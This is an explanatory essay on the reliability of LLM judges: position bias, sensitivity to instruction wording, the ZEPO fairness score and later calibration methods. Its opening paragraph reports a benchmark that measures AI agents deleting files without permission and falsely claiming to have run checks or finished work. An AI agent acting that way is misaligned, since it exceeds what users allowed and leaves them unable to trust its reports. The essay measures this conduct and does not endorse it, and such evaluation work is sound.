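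Other recent measures cover problems that a visitor may miss. Arena has added a factuality adjustment to its text and search scores. Its Alignment Index, published on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which AI agents carried out tasks for users. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work. Someone who votes on a confident final message may not know that the agent deleted a file without permission or never ran the checks it reported.

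These measures also depend on their definitions. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a change to a score for how reliably agents control a computer through typed commands. The new version counts failures per command, so a session without failures now counts in a model's favour. This changed the positions of many models.

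## Instructions given to LLM judges

Developers write the question that an LLM judge answers, whereas people who press a thumbs-up button decide for themselves what it means. *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports that some wordings of the question make a judge choose answer A far more often than answer B. Zhou and colleagues found that the judge agreed with people most under wordings that led it to choose A and B about equally often. By "fairer" they mean that the model's verdicts are balanced, not that human annotators are treated fairly.

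### Many wordings of one instruction

Zhou and colleagues used two small open models as judges, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. To judge summaries, the model received a source text, two summaries labelled A and B, and an instruction to say which was better on some quality, such as coherence. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instruction many times. For each version, the researchers recorded how often the judge chose A and how well its ranking correlated with human ratings.

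The correlation with human judgments varied widely, although all the versions were meant to ask the same question. When the researchers plotted it against the share of A verdicts, the points lay close to an arch that peaked near 50%.

They also compared balance with other signs of a good wording that need no human labels. Balance had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with human agreement. A related measure, which averages how strongly the model leans towards A or B, reached 0.75. Two measures of the model's confidence had no significant relationship with human agreement, so a developer could not have found the better wordings by looking for confident verdicts.

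Even a correlation of 0.95 does not show that lopsided verdicts cause poor agreement. A confusing instruction could cause both if the judge defaults to one letter when the question is unclear to it.

### The fairness score and the limit on accuracy

The score that Zhou and colleagues use for balance is minus the average distance of each answer's share from an equal share:

fairness = −(1/J) × (|1/J − share of answer 1| + … + |1/J − share of answer J|)

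J is the number of possible answers. If a judge chooses A in 80 of 100 pairs and B in 20, each share is 0.30 away from 0.50, so the score is −0.30. If it chooses A in 55 pairs, the score is −0.05. With two answers, the score ranges from −0.50, when a judge always gives the same letter, to 0, when it chooses each letter equally often.

A skewed judge cannot be very accurate. Suppose that people prefer A in 50 of 100 pairs and the judge chooses A in 80. Even if it finds all 50 pairs where A is better, its other 30 choices of A are wrong, so it can be right at most 70% of the time. If p is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses A, then

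accuracy ≤ 1 − |p − 0.5|

With two possible answers, the highest share of pairs a judge can get right is 1 plus the fairness score. One of the original instructions asked which summary had better fluency and told the judge to return "A" if A was better and "B" if B was better. It scored −0.417, so the judge gave the same letter in about 92% of pairs and could be right in at most 58%. A paraphrase that asked about "smoothness" as well as fluency scored −0.018, which raises the limit to 98%. Both wordings look neutral, and a person could not tell from reading them which one skews the judge.

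A high limit does not ensure high accuracy, and balance can improve with or without high accuracy. In an invented example, a judge sees 100 pairs in random order. It gets all 60 of the clear pairs right, and the other 40 are close.

| How the judge decides the close pairs | Times it chooses A | Limit on accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | 70 | 80% | 80% |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 100% | 80% |
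| Compares the content and gets 30 right | 50 | 100% | 90% |

A new wording that moved the judge from the first row to the second would improve only its fairness score. Moving the judge to the third row would improve more than that score, but the fairness score cannot distinguish the second row from the third. The higher correlations that Zhou and colleagues found suggest that the lopsided wordings had hidden some of their judges' ability. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that judges show the most bias on close pairs, so the example concentrates the bias there.

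### Searching for a balanced wording

Zhou and colleagues turned the fairness score into a search method called ZEPO, short for Zero-shot Evaluation-oriented Prompt Optimization. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes an instruction.
2. GPT-3.5 writes five paraphrases of it, with orders to be "diverse and creative" but to keep the name of the quality.
3. The judge applies each paraphrase to a large set of pairs that nobody has labelled.
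4. A program counts the verdicts and calculates each paraphrase's fairness score.
5. The paraphrase with the best score becomes the starting point for the next round, and the search stops after five rounds.

For SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings, each paraphrase needed 2,400 comparisons. Five rounds of five paraphrases therefore took 60,000 comparisons for each quality, which required a lot of computing but no human labelling.

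The researchers tested ZEPO on four qualities in SummEval and four in News Room, another collection of summaries. They also had the same models score each summary on its own, using two methods. The table gives average Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The averages for all eight qualities are published, and the others were calculated from the published results for each quality.

| Judge and test | Comparing, original instruction | Comparing, ZEPO instruction | Better scoring method |
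|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, all eight qualities | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B, News Room | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, SummEval | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3 8B, all eight qualities | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3 8B, News Room | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3 8B, SummEval | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

ZEPO improved the average in every row, but its lead over scoring comes entirely from News Room. On SummEval, comparisons made with the original instruction did badly, and ZEPO only raised them to the level of scoring. In a test on conversations, Llama-3's average rose from 0.08 to 0.29 when calculated from the results for the three separate qualities, though the paper lists the averages as 0.05 and 0.30.

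The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from selecting for balance. Zhou and colleagues compared ZEPO's wording with the original instruction, but not with a random paraphrase, which might also have helped if the original was unusually bad. However, the 0.95 correlation is evidence that selecting for balance adds something.

The search can also change what the judge is asked to assess. The original relevance instruction told the judge to penalise summaries that left out crucial details or added unnecessary ones. The paraphrase that ZEPO chose drops both criteria and asks which summary matches the article's main points in similar language. Its fairness score is almost perfect (−0.0003, up from −0.3625), but a developer who cared about omissions couldn't tell from the score that the instruction no longer covers them.

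### Showing each pair in both orders

A developer can correct position bias without touching the wording. The judge sees each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and the developer averages the probabilities it gives to each response. A constant preference for one position then cancels out. Zhou and colleagues tried this with Llama-3 8B on News Room and obtained these average correlations:

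| Instruction | One order | Both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| ZEPO | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Averaging over both orders raised the correlation by 0.13, more than the 0.08 from searching for a wording with ZEPO. Averaging doubles the number of comparisons but needs no search. After averaging, ZEPO added only 0.03, mostly from one of the four qualities.

The wording still mattered after both orders were averaged. For coherence on SummEval, Llama-3's correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 across paraphrases. The share of A verdicts stayed between about 49.5% and 51%, and a skew that small lowers the maximum possible accuracy by at most one point. The paraphrases must therefore have affected something other than the balance between A and B verdicts, such as how the judge interpreted "coherence".

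Zhou and colleagues see the same arch in these results and conclude that fairer preferences still help. The arch is hard to interpret here because, after averaging, the verdict no longer depends on which response came first. The share of A verdicts therefore depends mainly on which response in each pair happened to be labeled A. In 2,400 randomly ordered pairs, chance alone would typically move that share by about a percentage point.

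Balance can also hide position bias. If half of the pairs are long and half are short, a judge that always picks the first response in long pairs and the second in short pairs would choose each position equally often. It would get a perfect fairness score, although swapping the responses would reverse every verdict. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* therefore lists preference fairness separately from position consistency, which is how often the judge prefers the same response after a swap.

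Evaluators now often check whether a judge is consistent. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged every pair in both orders, and a response won only if the judge preferred it both times. This rule is simple and doesn't require access to the judge's probabilities, but it discards information about how strong each preference is. If a judge strongly prefers a response in one order and narrowly rejects it in the other, it favors that response overall. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders would reflect this, but under the rule the response doesn't win.

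### When an equal split is the wrong target

The target of 50% assumes that chance decides which response is A. Without such shuffling, the limit takes a more general form, where q is the share of pairs in which A really is better:

accuracy ≤ 1 − |p − q|

A judge should choose the first answer as often as the first answer is correct. RewardBench lists the correct answer first in every pair, so without shuffling, a judge that chose each position equally often could be right at most half the time, while one that always answered "A" would get a perfect score. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, therefore shuffled the pairs before testing judges. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, report that an earlier version of their own test, since withdrawn, always put the correct answer first.

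Shuffling does not justify an equal split between "yes" and "no". If 50 of 1,000 comments are toxic, a judge that calls 500 of them toxic is wrong about at least 450. Scores on a scale from 1 to 5 need not be evenly split either, because most of the texts may be good.

Ties cause a similar problem. With three possible answers, the fairness formula gives its best score when each is chosen a third of the time. That works when a judge picks the best of three shuffled responses, but not when the answers are "A", "B" and "tie", because shuffling doesn't change how many pairs are really tied. Zhou and colleagues write that their score extends to any number of answers, but this is true only if the answers are interchangeable.

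The sample must also be large. Among 20 shuffled pairs, the better response could easily be A in only seven, so a developer who chose the wording that gave ten A verdicts might pick a worse wording.

### Three later methods

ZEPO's results come from small models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Later researchers kept its central idea of improving a judge without human labels by making its verdicts more consistent, but they targeted other kinds of consistency. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adjusted a judge's probabilities so that its verdicts depend less on each response's position and letter. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brought ten judges closer to their average. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed training data that made a judge contradict itself across several responses.

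| Method | Measure of inconsistency | Before → after | Match with human or reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalibraEval, with ChatGPT on RewardBench | Gap between recall for A and for B (standard deviation) | 16.8 → 5.5 points | Accuracy 65.3% → 67.1% |
| UDA | Spread of the ten judges' ratings (standard deviation) | 194 → 71 points | Correlation 0.65 → 0.81 |
| UDA, without data on the judge's own answer | Same | 194 → 66 points | Correlation 0.65 → 0.51 |
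| ELSPR | Responses caught in circular preferences | 64.3% → 50.5% | Agreement up by 0.6% |

Consistency improved greatly in every row. Agreement with the labels improved a lot in one row, improved slightly in two, and got worse in another.

**CalibraEval.** A judge that chooses A too often may favour the first response or the letter "A" itself. Li and colleagues separate these by showing each pair in several arrangements, three of which enter the calculation:

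1. Response 1 has the letter A and comes first.
2. Response 1 keeps the letter A but comes second.
3. Response 2 has the letter A and comes first.

A judge that goes by content should give "A" the same probability in arrangements 1 and 2, and its probabilities for "A" in arrangements 1 and 3 should add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.8 and 0.5, which add up to 1.3. Lowering them to 0.65 and 0.35 removes the excess and still favours response 1. CalibraEval learns one adjustment curve for a whole set of pairs by reducing

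loss = (g₁ + g₃ − 1)² + (g₁ − g₂)² − 0.5 × (g₁ − g₃)²

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the adjusted probabilities of "A" in the three arrangements. The first two terms penalise inconsistency, and the last rewards distinguishing between the two responses. Without the last term, the program could avoid both penalties by setting every probability to 0.5, which would not show which response is better.

Recall for A is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses A when A is correct. If the correct answers are split evenly between A and B, ChatGPT's recall gap means it chose one option about 67% of the time. That skew alone would limit accuracy to about 83%, but ChatGPT's accuracy was 65%. Skew was therefore not its main problem, which may be why removing most of it raised accuracy by less than 2 points. GPT-4o was already consistent and barely changed.

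Li and colleagues also tried telling the judges to avoid position bias and be as objective as possible. On average across three tests, this lowered ChatGPT's consistency (Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.41 to 0.35) and barely changed GPT-4o's.

CalibraEval requires the probability that the judge assigns to each answer, but Norman and colleagues report that most of the providers in their 2026 tests did not release these probabilities.

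**UDA.** Some judges overrate their own answers. Zhang and colleagues had ten models answer the same requests and judge one another's answers, and calculated an Elo rating for each model from each judge's verdicts. An ordinary Elo update is

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

K sets how far one comparison can move the rating. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to replace the win or loss with a value in between. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own, so it can discount a win that may reflect self-preference. Training pulls every judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges.

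When the researchers withheld the data on the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with people fell below its starting level. Judges can agree on a wrong answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most of them share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the average will contain it too.

The simple average of the ten judges' ratings correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings, compared with 0.81 for single judges using UDA. Anyone already running ten judges might do better to average their ratings than to use UDA. All of these correlations are based on ratings of only ten models.

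**ELSPR.** A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Tripathi and colleagues' judges sometimes did. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the responses judged by Qwen2.5-Max belonged to such a cycle. The share of wrong verdicts could be much lower. If a judge ranks seven responses consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one verdict out of 21 puts all seven in a cycle.

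Position bias adds to the number of responses counted as part of a cycle, because Yu and colleagues count a pair as tied if the verdict changes when the two responses are swapped. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three count as part of a cycle, although C may be close to both in quality.

ELSPR decides which verdicts to discard by counting wins within each cycle, and this removed about a fifth of the training data. A judge trained on the rest produced fewer cycles but agreed with people only slightly more often. There may have been little room for improvement, because agreement between the human annotators was just 65.7%, according to a figure Yu and colleagues cite.

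### Position bias in the judges of 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including several that had come out that year. They measured position bias as the distance of A's share of wins from 50%, after showing each pair in both orders. They also measured agreement with expert judgments of 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench. Six of the judges show how loosely the two are connected:

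| Judge | Distance of A's share from 50% | Kappa with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 points | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 0.41 |

Balance and kappa were only weakly correlated across the 21 judges, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini was nearly balanced but had the lowest kappa, while DeepSeek V3.2 was clearly skewed and had the third highest.

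This is consistent with the 0.95 that Zhou and colleagues found, because they compared many wordings for one judge, while Norman and colleagues compared many judges under one wording. Balance may help a developer choose between instructions for one judge, but it is a poor guide to which judge to use, since judges differ in ability much more than one judge's performance differs between two paraphrases. Several of the newer judges are also so close to 50% that searching for more balanced instructions could raise their accuracy limit by less than 2 points.

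Repeating a test does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would make the same choice every time. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a reliability of 0.992, and also the most skewed.

Position had more influence when the task was difficult. The median judge changed its verdict after the order of the answers was swapped in 9% of MT-Bench pairs, but in 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 8% to 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues used one instruction throughout and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently.

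### Wording effects in the judges of 2026

Rewording the instructions changes LLM judges' verdicts even when they aren't choosing between A and B. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five models give scores or yes/no answers on 12 datasets, using an original instruction and four paraphrases. Agreement between the five wordings averaged a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.89 when the models repeated an identical prompt and 0.80 for ten people given the same set of wordings.

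The paraphrases may not have been fully equivalent. Judges had to decide whether a response was "understandable" under one version and "clear and easy to comprehend" under another, which is a higher standard. Human raters scored pairs of instructions on how well they matched in the task they described, and the average was 76 out of 100. But people who used these instructions remained fairly consistent, so differences in meaning probably explain only part of the models' inconsistency.

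Average kappa also varied with the type of question. It was 0.69 when models judged whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, and 0.28 when they rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10. In Reiter and colleagues' study, tweet labels also depended on the task design, even though the wording stayed the same, so the effects of task design and wording could add up.

Individual verdicts can change a lot while the overall results barely change. Subasic and colleagues compared the original instruction with the best of the five on three datasets. The correlations, apparently with human ratings, were 0.42 and 0.44 on the first, 0.47 and 0.49 on the second, and 0.49 for both on the third. Even a perfect search would have gained at most 0.02 on these datasets, whereas ZEPO's gains were large. This may be because these judges were not choosing between A and B, so they had no bias towards one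 letter that a better wording could remove.

Subasic and colleagues conclude that newer models have the same weakness, but their evidence is thin. They measured agreement between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, and found a kappa of 0.82 on objective tasks and 0.25 on summaries. Low agreement doesn't show that either model is sensitive to wording, because two models can disagree even if each one's judgments stay the same across wordings.

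Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the effect of wording from a judge's ordinary inconsistency. Each of 25 judges saw each of 880 items four times, twice under one wording and twice under another:

cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

If a judge gives the same answer 95% of the time when it sees the same prompt again and 80% of the time when the wording changes, rewording reduces its consistency by 15 percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared this drop across four tasks. It was largest when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, at roughly three times the next largest. Coherence still had the largest drop when they reduced the scale to two values, so the extra chances to disagree on a five-point scale don't fully explain the result. Developers choosing between scoring and comparing may want to consider this sensitivity to wording.

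*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found in a much smaller test that switching to an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Both judges were small OpenAI models. With 20 trials per version, some of these changes could be due to chance.

A single word can also bias the answers to a question that looks neutral. The survey on *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes an experiment with comparative maths problems that had known answers. Even when questions were logically equivalent, their wording pushed models towards "more", "less" or "equal", depending on which of those words the question contained.

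Developers can reduce the influence of any one wording by using several and combining the verdicts. Running five wordings costs five times as much as running one, but Subasic and colleagues report that a selective version keeps 86% of the improvement in stability at about twice the cost of a single prompt. Combining verdicts cannot correct an error that every wording shares.

### The human scores have an instrument too

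All the studies here that report human agreement treat human answers as the standard, and those answers also came from a particular set of questions. In SummEval, experts rated summaries from 1 to 5, while ZEPO's LLM judges had to choose between two summaries. Some of the disagreement between the experts and the judges may come from the difference in format alone, since people's own scores and choices often conflict.

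The experts were not always consistent either. When Bellibatlu and colleagues prepared SummEval for their test, they had a rule for dropping summaries with identical text but conflicting expert ratings. If such summaries are left in, a judge that always gives the same text the same rating cannot match the experts perfectly.

Bellibatlu and colleagues report that MT-Bench annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70% of the usable comparisons. The longer responses may have been better. But if annotators partly rewarded length itself, an instruction that encouraged an LLM judge to prefer longer responses would raise its agreement with them.

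ZEPO's wordings therefore brought the judges closer to one set of human ratings, which is a narrower result than bringing them closer to what people prefer. Guerdan and colleagues showed that changing the answer form for annotators can change which judge looks best, and it might also change which judge instruction looks best. Researchers could test this by asking people about the same summaries under two different instructions, then checking whether the same judge wording comes closest to both sets of answers.
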